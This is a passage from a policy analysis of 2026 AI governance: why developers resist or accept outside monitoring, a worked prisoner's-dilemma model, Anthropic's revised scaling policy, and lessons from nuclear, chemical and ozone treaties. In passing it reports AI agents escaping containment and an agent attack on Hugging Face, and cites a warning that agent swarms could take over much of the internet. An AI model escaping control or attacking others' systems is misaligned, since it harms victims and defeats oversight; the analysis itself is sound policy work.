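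The Pentagon argued that it did not intend to spy on Americans illegally or take humans out of decisions to use force, but that elected governments and the law, rather than suppliers, should set the limits on an army. A commander cannot easily plan an operation around software whose maker might object. Amodei replied that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had fallen behind the technology. For example, officials can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

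The Pentagon's argument is a strong reason to buy from another company, but it does not explain why the government needed to punish Anthropic. A supplier can normally refuse a sale, and the supply chain label was meant for companies that might let an adversary sabotage American systems.

Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate Pentagon designation made under another law, so the military could keep excluding Anthropic while that case continued. Neither interim ruling settled how far a developer may restrict military use.

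Anthropic was asking the government to limit its own conduct, but only by contract and only for one product. Even if the Pentagon had agreed, the company could have done little to check what officers did with Claude on a classified network.

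## Why AI developers resist monitoring, and when they accept it

An AI developer can believe that its technology is dangerous and still have reasons to keep inspectors out. Inspectors might leak its secrets, delay a release or gather evidence that ends up in court. Officials might use what they learn to overrule the company, and its duties might grow over time. An unmonitored rival could also take its customers. These worries led developers to oppose some laws and drop some promises, although in 2026 a few also let outsiders see more than any American law required.

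### Secrets, delay and lawsuits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows what one developer is willing to share. Anthropic promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months. It can remove trade secrets from the public version, but an outside reviewer gets a nearly complete text. Anthropic may withhold material from reviewers to obey the law or protect its legal rights, but not merely because the material is sensitive or might leak. Reviewers must keep details such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential, but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company.

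If a confidentiality agreement protects Anthropic well enough from a private reviewer, a similar duty could probably protect it from a government one. But Anthropic chooses its private reviewers, and a company may trust people it has chosen more than an inspector the government sends.

Giving evaluators access to a model is riskier for a developer than giving them a report. Since mid-October 2026, six METR researchers have had almost the same access to new Claude models as Anthropic's staff, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also begun to confine its most sensitive models to tightly restricted computing clusters. Evaluators can run their tests on a developer's own machines without taking a copy of the weights, which best addresses the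 fear of theft. But evaluators could still remember a training method and use it in a later job, and PhRMA's members saw a similar risk in biological inspections.

Delay is a serious disadvantage because the leading developers are so close together. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial". He estimated that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 30-day government review could use up half of a company's two-month lead, unless the rival has to wait too.

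Testers can do some of their work while the developer is still preparing the launch, which shortens the wait. Anthropic has also shown that a developer can accept some delay. It moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The rise is poor evidence that investors like delay, because Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also described how Claude was speeding up Anthropic's software development. Mynavi News reports that this passage attracted attention as shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell. Anthropic could also choose how long to delay, which it could not do with a government review.

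The fear of lawsuits is reasonable, since California's case against OpenAI relies heavily on facts the company disclosed. Lawmakers could protect incident reports from use in court, but broad immunity would remove one of a developer's reasons to be careful. Amodei himself wants companies that fail to take proper care to remain open to civil liability, even if they have obeyed every AI rule. The better reply to the companies is that secrecy offers them little protection when an AI agent damages someone else's systems. The victim may discover the intrusion, as Hugging Face did, and a court can then order the developer to hand over its records.

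### Discretion and growing duties

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the company's case depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. A regulator with the power to block a model would take the final decision away from all of them.

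Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected to that prospect in comments reported by Freedom Bunker. He complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. His objection gained some support in June, when the American government took Anthropic's models offline without published criteria.

A law could set the criteria and let companies appeal. Anthropic's October bill would have required a judge's order and an imminent disaster before the government could stop a model. At the end of November, Amodei went further and proposed that officials should be able to stop a company from releasing, training or internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society, as long as they followed a clear procedure. He proposed principles rather than a draft law, so a bill based on them could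 still set a very high threshold.

Companies also have good reason to expect that modest duties will grow, as the limits on CFCs did. In Fortune (2026), Amodei said Silicon Valley libertarians commonly believe that all regulation slows technology and leads to "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He thought this view was too simple, and so was the opposite view that regulation simply restrains corporations for the benefit of ordinary people. Le Pogam did complain of capture, arguing that rules only large companies could afford to follow would keep newcomers out. Amodei answers that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain size.

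In the announcement of its new policy, Anthropic (2026) promised proposals for a "regulatory ladder", under which rules become stricter as the risk increases. Such a ladder addresses developers' fear of growing duties better than a promise to keep those duties small, because developers could see in advance what rules a more capable model would face. They would still have to trust officials not to add requirements for reasons other than risk.

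### The rival that nobody monitors

A secrecy agreement or a faster review does not help a company whose competitor faces no review. While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, according to Freedom Bunker. American companies and officials also fear that a slowdown in the United States alone would give China the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

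National law can solve this problem among American developers by covering all of them, though it cannot cover a Chinese company that sells nothing in the United States. Monitoring can also reassure companies about their competitors. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked how a developer could verify that its competitors were following good practice. They argued that claims outsiders can check would reduce the pressure to cut corners for a competitive advantage. A company that objects to being the only one monitored may therefore want monitoring that also covers its competitors.

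### A game with two developers

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An example with two developers and invented numbers shows how this can happen with monitoring.

Each developer earns 100. Monitoring costs a company 10, and a company that accepts it alone also loses 15 in sales to its rival. Each unmonitored company adds a 10% chance of an accident that would cost each company 60, for instance because customers lose trust in AI, so it adds an expected loss of 6 for each. The table gives company A's earnings first and company B's second.

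| | B accepts monitoring | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts monitoring | 90, 90 | 69, 109 |
| A refuses | 109, 69 | 88, 88 |

If both companies accept monitoring, each pays 10 and keeps 90. If neither does, each bears an expected loss of 12 from their combined accident risk and keeps 88. If only A accepts, it pays 10 for monitoring, loses 15 in sales to B and bears an expected loss of 6 from B's accident risk, leaving it with 69. B gains the 15 in sales, bears the same expected loss of 6 and ends up with 109.

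If B accepts, A can earn 109 by refusing or 90 by accepting. If B refuses, A can earn 88 or 69. The difference is 19 in both cases:

gain from refusing = monitoring cost + lost sales − expected loss from own accident risk = 10 + 15 − 6 = 19

Both companies would therefore refuse and earn 88 each, although they would earn 90 each if they both cooperated. Each gains only 2 by cooperating, so if monitoring cost more than 12, both would prefer no monitoring.

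A penalty can change the result if a company that refuses expects to lose more than 19. The expected loss is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the government detects one refusal in five, the fine has to exceed 95, because 20% of 95 is 19. A government with few inspectors needs a larger fine to have the same effect.

Cheaper inspection reduces a company's gain from refusing monitoring but does not eliminate it. Cutting the cost of inspection from 10 to 2 lowers the gain to 11, and even free inspection leaves a gain of 9, because the monitored company still loses sales. Cheap inspection would therefore need to be combined with some other pressure, such as a fine, but the fine could be smaller.

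A more expensive accident could make both companies accept monitoring without outside pressure. It would have to cost each company more than 250, which is two and a half times what each earns. At 250, 10% of the accident's cost is 25, which equals the monitoring cost plus the lost sales.

Developers count only their own losses in this calculation. An accident might do 1,000 of damage to hospitals and banks, but if each developer lost only 60, each would make the same choice as before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Civil liability would make developers take more of the possible damage into account, though a company cannot pay more than it has.

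### The threat of a law

A company may also accept monitoring to avoid a law that does not yet exist. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements between polluters and a regulator that could seek legislation if they failed to agree. They found that a more likely law generally leads to larger voluntary cuts in pollution. A simplified version of the idea gives the most that a company would spend on a voluntary agreement if the agreement prevented the law:

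highest acceptable cost = probability of the law × cost of the law

If a developer expects a law to cost it 40 and thinks the law has a 25% chance of passing, it would accept a voluntary agreement costing up to 10, which is just enough to cover monitoring in the game. At 75%, it would accept one costing up to 30. DuPont reasoned similarly in 1986, when it expected strict American rules on CFCs and supported international limits.

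The calculation is less reliable when several companies face the same threat. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example in which two firms each earn 100 and emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16 and threatens a tax if the firms miss the target. If both cut emissions, each earns 96. If only one does, it has to make the whole cut and earns 84, while the other still earns 100. If neither does, the tax leaves each with 64. Each firm would rather make the cut alone than pay the tax, but would most like the other to make it. One firm therefore volunteers and the other free-rides, and the regulator still gets the full reduction.

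Similarly, if Congress decided that the outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI made a law unnecessary, every other American developer would also benefit. But Congress would have less reason to be satisfied with a few volunteers than it would with pollution, because one polluter can make extra cuts on another's behalf, while inspections at Anthropic don't make a rival's models safer.

Free-riding also weakens the threat in the monitoring game. A company gains 19 by refusing and would lose 40 if the law passed, so the threat changes its decision only if refusing raises the chance of a law by more than 19 ÷ 40, or 47.5 percentage points. Few individual refusals would make Congress that much more likely to pass one.

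American developers have had reasons to think a law was unlikely. Axios put the share of the stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40%, and the Los Angeles Times reported that Trump has warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose". But 64% of Americans said in a September AP-NORC poll, reported by CityNews, that AI was developing too fast, and the Democrats then won both chambers of Congress.

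Amodei's position changed around the time of that election. Anthropic's October bill would have overridden some state laws, but by 30 November he wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas. He also supported wider powers to stop dangerous models. One would expect these changes from a company that thought a law had become more likely. But he also cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors, and it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which reason mattered more.

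### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 required it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic dropped this promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, citing a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. A developer that pauses alone is in the same position as the company in the game that is the only one to accept monitoring and earns 69.

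The new policy makes Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic will match their protections and delay its own models if necessary.
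- If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will try to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions apply. Monitoring all developers could supply that information. Without monitoring, a company that has promised to match its rivals' protections may have no way of finding out what those protections are.

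Besides citing competition, Anthropic said that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But those results did not prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also ambiguous. Anthropic added that some of the strictest safeguards might be beyond any single company, citing a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The game leaves out both problems, because its two companies know the exact chance of an accident and can always buy monitoring for 10.

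thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. This could also damage later agreements, since a developer deciding whether to trust a rival's promise now has an example of one that lasted less than three years.

However, a promise to pause is different from an agreement to be monitored, and the same revision let outsiders learn more. It introduced the regular risk reports and required outside review of reports on highly capable models when the public version leaves out important information, though Anthropic said its models did not yet meet that condition. The company gave up a promise that could have been very expensive and took on much cheaper duties, which is consistent with the game.

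Its decision nine months later to postpone pretraining is harder to explain. Anthropic did not wait for its rivals to do the same, and Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He also said the company would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. Anthropic was evidently willing to pause after it had stopped promising to, which suggests that it objected to losing its discretion at least as much as to losing time.

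### The calls for a joint slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who led the field. A credible slowdown would require several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another, according to Quartz. Amodei's September essay turned this into a three-step plan. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, democratic countries and their developers would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would finally seek a wider agreement that included China.

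Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Musk's support was limited. He later said that research was unlikely to slow down but companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

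The calls fit the game, in which both companies prefer joint monitoring but neither wants to go first. What the companies did afterwards is better evidence, because statements of support are easy to make. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI followed. Under the numbers in the game, Anthropic should have refused. Either the evaluators were less of a burden than the game assumes, or Anthropic expected some benefit from being first.

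Anthropic was more cautious about the speed of research. It is trialing a rule that keeps a newly trained frontier model out of work on improving future models for 14 days, except for safety and security research. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. This may be partly because the rule is a trial, but one would also expect a shorter wait from a company worried about its rivals.

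Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent developers from arranging a joint slowdown, even if they want one. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel, whatever its purpose. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto quotes China's Global Times as calling the idea an attempt to preserve American dominance.

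Critics have suggested more selfish motives. The Los Angeles Times reported a suspicion that Amodei and Altman were trying to please investors before their companies went public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft of its share prospectus. Alberto points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of everyone else, so a slowdown need not have threatened their position. The two companies in the game are equal, but a real leader might gain from limits that kept others from catching up. Embedded evaluators are difficult to explain this way, since they give outsiders a chance to find fault with the leader first.

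### Political spending

The threat calculation also gives companies a reason to spend money on politics. If a campaign reduced the chance of the law from 75% to 25%, it would save a developer 20 on average, half of the law's cost of 40, so the developer would be willing to spend up to 20 on it. But the developer might also spend money promoting a law that bound its rivals, because moving from 88 to 90 in the game requires everyone to accept monitoring.

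There are examples of both resistance and acceptance. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president campaigned against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In June 2026, Amodei promised in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to give substantial money to support policy proposals. Those proposals, set out in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators, which goes further than the laws of California and New York.

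These examples are weak evidence, because self-interest could explain spending on either side and an executive's political donations may not reflect his company's policy. Stronger evidence would be a developer paying to promote a law that would cost it more than its rivals, or continuing to fund a campaign for regulation after the bill lost the provisions that suited the company.

### Belief, staff and reputation

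The game assumes that companies care only about money, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. Some of the company's recent decisions have been expensive enough to give readers reason to take such statements seriously. Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees into safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is moving more than 100 others.

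Even a developer that sincerely fears a catastrophe has a reason not to fall behind its rivals, because it may expect a less careful company to take the lead. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise to pause. A company that cared only about profit could have given the same reason, so the decision is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives.

Employees can put pressure on a company in ways its competitors cannot. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July 2026 more than 1,200 people working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the American government to help plan a slowdown. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". These workers are hard to replace, and some of them know about problems long before an outside inspector could.

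Companies differ in how much they let employees say. Anthropic's policy promises to give staff the full risk reports, let them report breaches anonymously, and leave them free to raise safety concerns in public after they leave the company. In October three researchers whom OpenAI had fired wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to outsiders, including inspectors, who depend on such conversations.

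Amodei also thinks that competition for staff can improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the person to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. A company would gain by accepting monitoring, even if no other company did, if this attracted employees and customers worth more than 19 to it. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he gives no figures for how often companies respond this way. OpenAI quickly decided to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators, which is consistent with his account, but OpenAI was also facing investigations over the Hugging Face attack at the time.

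## Which weak agreements became strong

Nuclear safeguards and the ozone treaties began with few obligations and became strict, while the Biological Weapons Convention and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme stayed weak for decades. The table compares these four cases with the other older cases and the AI arrangements, and gives the number of years from the first commitment to the first legal duty that applied to every member or every large company.

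| Case | First commitment | Years to a binding duty | Who verified | Event that forced change | Industry's position | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Rules for small reactors, 1961 | 9 | IAEA inspectors | Iraq's secret programme, exposed in 1991 | Feared espionage and unequal burdens | Inspections almost everywhere, but many states lack the stronger protocol |
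| Chemical weapons | Convention with inspections, 1993 | 4 | OPCW inspectors | Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s | Helped to write the rules | About 200 industry inspections a year |
| Biological weapons | Ban without inspections, 1972 | 3 | Nobody | Soviet programme, revealed from 1989, but no reform followed | Drug companies opposed routine visits | Still no inspectors |
| Ozone | Convention without limits, 1985 | 4 | States' own reports, plus measurements of the air | Ozone losses found in 1985 and 1988 | Opposed limits, then backed a phase-out | Main chemicals phased out, replacements restricted |
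| Responsible Care | Code of conduct, 1988 | Never | Companies, then outside auditors | Bhopal, 1984 | Ran the programme | Audits of management, no limits on emissions |
| INPO | Institute founded in 1979 | Law came first | INPO's own teams | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Ran the institute | Still active alongside the NRC |
| American AI pledges | White House commitments, 2023 | 0.3, until repeal in 2025 | Mostly the companies | Mythos and the agents' escapes, 2026 | Signed, and some offered more | New accord without penalties |
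| European code | Code of practice, 2025 | Law came first | AI Office | Escapes of 2026 led to inquiries | Most large developers signed, Meta refused | Power to fine, no fine yet |
| American state laws | California's SB 53, 2025 | 0.3 | Mainly attorneys general | None for SB 53 | Fought the 2024 bill, divided over SB 53 | In force in California, New York next |
| Foreign testing | Voluntary tests by Britain's AISI | None yet | AISI | White House request to wait, September 2026 | Cooperated, but deferred to Washington | Access that Washington can interrupt |

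The legal duty that followed most quickly from a pledge was also the shortest-lived. Biden's order requiring AI developers to report to the government came three months after the 2023 pledges and lasted less than 15 months. The ban on germ weapons became binding within three years, but the Soviet Union broke it on a vast scale.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had inspectors from the start. If one traces it back to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas in war but provided no inspections, then a weak agreement led to a strong one after 68 years.

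### The argument for starting weak

Governments can adopt a non-binding text quickly, and more of them will join because they face no penalty for breaking it, according to K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a research programme at Britain's Institute of Development Studies. They can also revise it more easily as the technology changes. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics applies to all 194 of its member states, and K4DD rates it among the most inclusive measures for that reason. But wide adoption shows only that states were willing to accept the text.

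Supporters of starting with a weak agreement expect it to change its members. Governments meet regularly, exchange data and learn how serious the problem is and what a solution would cost. A permanent staff gains experience, officials begin to trust their foreign counterparts, and governments later accept strict limits they would have refused at the start. Nuclear safeguards and the ozone treaties partly fit this description. Early inspections gave officials experience of admitting inspectors, and the ozone panels told governments how quickly industry could stop using CFCs.

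The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argue that states generally keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. They attribute most violations to vague wording, a lack of money or staff, or economic and social changes outside the state's control. They recommend technical help, better ways to settle disputes and more openness. If they are right, an AI agreement might not need penalties.

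### The argument against it

In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs used data on 21 environmental agreements to question whether agreements meant to transform their members become more demanding. He, Danish and Barsoom also criticised the idea in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000). Twenty-one agreements in a single field are limited evidence for a rule about all treaties. Governments may also choose a broad, undemanding design because an issue is too contentious for any other, in which case the design did not cause the lack of progress.

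Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argued that a state may comply with a treaty because the treaty requires little. They compared treaties to school orchestras, which may make few mistakes despite rarely rehearsing if they play only easy pieces. They therefore measured an agreement's "depth", the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

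Deeper agreements usually make cheating more profitable, so they need stronger penalties. Suppose members punish a cheat by suspending cooperation for a time. Ignoring interest, the suspension has to last at least this long:

periods of suspension = gain from cheating once ÷ benefit of cooperation per period

If a state gains 30 by cheating and cooperation is worth 10 a year, suspending cooperation for three years cancels the gain. If a more ambitious treaty doubles the yearly benefit to 20 but raises the gain from cheating to 120, the suspension must last six years. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of a two-period suspension could enforce a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent suspension could not enforce a cut of more than about 37%.

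World trade agreements began with weak enforcement and became stronger. Under the original rules, an accused government could block a ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed on deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which lets retaliation go ahead unless every member objects.

Oil tankers are an even better example for AI. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but ships discharged many times the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could check in port. A port could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. An AI rule could similarly require secure test environments and complete logs, which are easier to check than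 a promise that agents will behave. However, logs would only record an agent's escape, not prevent it in the way that separate tanks keep oil out of the ballast water.

Depth also helps in judging the December 2026 milestones. If OpenAI and Anthropic have an outside auditor by the end of the month, they will have kept a promise. But both had already invited outside assessors in, so meeting the deadline required little beyond what they were doing.

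### How strong is the objection?

Downs and colleagues doubted that even the Montreal Protocol was deep, citing economists who thought it had mostly written down cuts in CFCs that polluters were already prepared to make. That criticism fits the modest limits of 1987 better than the complete phase-out that followed. Dugoua's finding that research into substitutes rose after the treaty also counts against the criticism. The protocol also had trade penalties, so its success is compatible with Downs and colleagues' main argument about enforcement.

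They conceded that new technology, changing prices and new ideas had done more for international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They still recommended enforcement because governments know how to impose penalties but know little about how to change one another's preferences.

Treaties in general have a poor record. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments wanted. Retaliation may explain why trade treaties succeed, but countries also profit directly from trade. The review measured treaties' effects, not whether weak treaties become stronger.

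If enforcement is difficult among many states, a few committed ones could begin alone. Downs and colleagues suggested in 1996 that such a group could set and enforce higher standards, though they said they did not know whether states had to choose between many members and deep cooperation. They returned to the question in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), which considers in what order and how quickly an agreement should admit new members.

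Governments do not always have to choose between wide membership and strict limits. The Montreal Protocol achieved both by giving poorer countries money and later deadlines. A small group of countries achieves little if the main source of danger remains outside it. For example, strict rules in Britain and Canada alone would not cover most frontier developers. The EU can do more because foreign companies want to sell their models there.

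Easy agreement may also make a treaty fragile. *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, argues that treaties which faced little domestic opposition often lack experienced interest groups to defend them later. It contrasts the treaty that created the International Criminal Court with the more durable world trade rules, which governments negotiated amid intense political conflict. The chemical convention had such a defender in the American chemical industry when the Senate debated it in 1997. It is unclear who would defend the White House accord if a signatory withdrew, since the six companies signed it at a lunch and no legislature debated it.

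### The climate treaties as a further test

The 1992 climate convention had many of the features that supporters of weak initial agreements recommend. Almost every state joined, members met every year, and a scientific panel reported regularly. In 1997 governments added the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries, but the United States never ratified it.

For about 15 years, governments mainly aimed to create and then extend binding climate rules, according to C2ES's *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*. They expected the 2009 Copenhagen summit to continue that work, but it produced a non-binding accord. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010), Keohane and Victor thought the UN climate convention could still grow into a comprehensive system if the main governments' preferences converged, but recommended a looser set of linked agreements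 in the meantime. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and submits a new one every five years, but faces no penalty for missing it.

The climate treaties began with a general promise, adopted binding limits under Kyoto, and then weakened under Paris, which lets each state set its own target. Paris did obtain targets from China and India, which had none under Kyoto, but the United States has left it twice. Although governments learned a great deal about the problem, cutting emissions remained expensive and staying outside carried no serious penalty.

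Strict agreements can also lose their verification. Russia halted American inspections under the New START nuclear arms treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could properly check whether the other did.

### Conditions that helped agreements grow

Five conditions recur in the agreements that became strong: a scheduled review, an existing inspectorate, penalties for non-participants, a credible threat of legislation and a shock.

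Scheduled reviews give supporters of stricter rules regular chances to propose them. Many environmental treaties provide for reviews of their own effectiveness (Selin and Selin 2026), so reviews alone cannot explain the ozone treaties' unusual success. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention also hold reviews, but any one of them can block a reform. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure let a two-thirds majority tighten a limit for everyone.

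An inspectorate that already exists can respond quickly to a failure. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA began taking environmental samples under its existing powers, years before governments approved the Additional Protocol. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could do anything similar.

States outside the ozone and chemical treaties lost trade, and a nuclear company outside INPO risked losing affordable insurance. The prospect of a law put similar pressure on DuPont. Responsible Care had no comparable penalty for outsiders.

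Shocks don't reliably predict which weak agreements become strong, because the agreements that stayed weak had them too. The Bhopal disaster, for example, led only to Responsible Care. Laurens's *Institutional Adaptation in Slow Motion*, a study of the UN convention on desertification, argues that change happens when a problem, a solution and political receptivity coincide at a critical moment. In 2001, the negotiations on biological weapons had the problem and a draft solution, but the American government was not receptive.

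None of the older agreements had all five conditions. The ozone treaties had no inspectors, and states that refused nuclear safeguards did not face a stricter law. Still, penalties and the threat of law distinguish the stronger agreements from the weaker ones better than reviews or shocks do. Nuclear safeguards are the main exception, since India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the treaty and kept their weapons.

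### Which conditions the AI arrangements have

| Arrangement | Scheduled review | Existing inspectorate | Penalties for outsiders | Law in waiting | Shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No, only deadlines for the companies | A testing centre without powers | None | Bills in Congress, which Trump could veto | Escapes of 2026 |
| European code | Periodic, under the AI Act | AI Office | More requests for information | Already in force | Escapes of 2026 |
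| State laws | California reviews its law's definitions every year from 2027 | New York's new office from 2027 | The law covers every large developer | Illinois audits from 2028 | Escapes of 2026 |
| AISI's foreign testing | None | AISI | None | No legal right to test | Mythos and the escapes |
| US–China dialogue | Regular meetings, but no limits to review | None | None | None | Escapes of 2026 |

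The European code has the most in its favour. Its weak point is that the AI Office may choose not to use its powers, even after a review or an incident. The White House accord has little in its favour besides the shock and the possibility of a law, though a law became a more serious possibility when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. AISI has expert testers but depends on the goodwill of the companies and the American government. The US–China dialogue does not yet contain a commitment that governments could strengthen.

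### When a pledge delays a law

A company has a reason to sign a pledge if doing so makes a more expensive law less likely, as the model of firms' choices predicts. Governments may then accept the pledge as a substitute for the law. OpenAI sought something similar in 2025, when it asked California to treat companies that had signed the European code as meeting the state's own requirements.

The evidence is mixed on whether voluntary agreements hold back government regulation. AI companies' 2023 pledges did not delay Biden's executive order on AI, because his officials had planned both. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, did not stop American regulation from growing either. But critics of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, thought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied on the industry too much.

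The danger therefore seems greatest when the government accepting the pledge does not want a law, which describes the September 2026 accord better than the 2023 pledges. Congress could reduce the risk by setting a date for compulsory audits to begin unless the companies have shown that the voluntary ones work.

But a pledge can also make a law easier to pass. Once a company has hired auditors and built the systems they need, a legal duty to do the same requires little more of it and also binds its competitors. OpenAI backed compulsory audits two months before it named its own assessors, so a company can support a legal requirement and also act voluntarily.

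### Treaties take years and models take months

The IAEA's members took about six years after the 1991 Gulf War to approve the Additional Protocol, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect 13 years after Bush presented the American draft. By comparison, Google released four models in about five weeks in the autumn of 2026.

A rule based on computing power shows what such a delay would mean. If the computing needed for a given level of performance kept halving about every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the need after *t* months would be:

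operations needed later = operations needed today × (1/2)^(t/8)

California's law sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. If training a model takes that many today, training an equally capable one would take about 6 × 10^25 in six months, 2 × 10^25 in 18 months and 2 × 10^23 in six years. Developers would probably still train some models above the threshold, but models as capable as today's could fall far below it. These figures are extrapolated from past language models, and six years is a long time to extrapolate.

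Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol became binding on members six months after official notice. A treaty or law could set the general duty and let a technical body update the thresholds, using published criteria and allowing appeals. The American order of June 2026 already gives the NSA's director a similar task.

Politicians can also act quickly when they ask for little. The White House accord came roughly ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and the first deadlines followed in December. That speed is the best argument for starting with a voluntary text, but it would be much weaker if the text took as long to strengthen as the nuclear rules did.

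### The limits of eight cases

Eight cases, two of which contain a pair of contrasting programmes, are too few to establish which conditions are necessary, because five conditions that can each be present or absent allow 32 combinations. The cases are also not a random sample. Well-known agreements are easier to study than weak ones that disappeared without trace, so agreements may grow stronger less often than this list suggests.

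The cases are also not independent. Governments modelled the OPCW on the IAEA, and the drafters of the failed biological protocol borrowed from the chemical convention. The four AI arrangements involve many of the same companies and responded to the same incidents in 2026, so they are closer to one case than to four.

The AI arrangements are also young. The oldest American pledge dates from July 2023. Three years after the IAEA adopted its first rules, nuclear safeguards still covered only what the agency had supplied and what states chose to submit.
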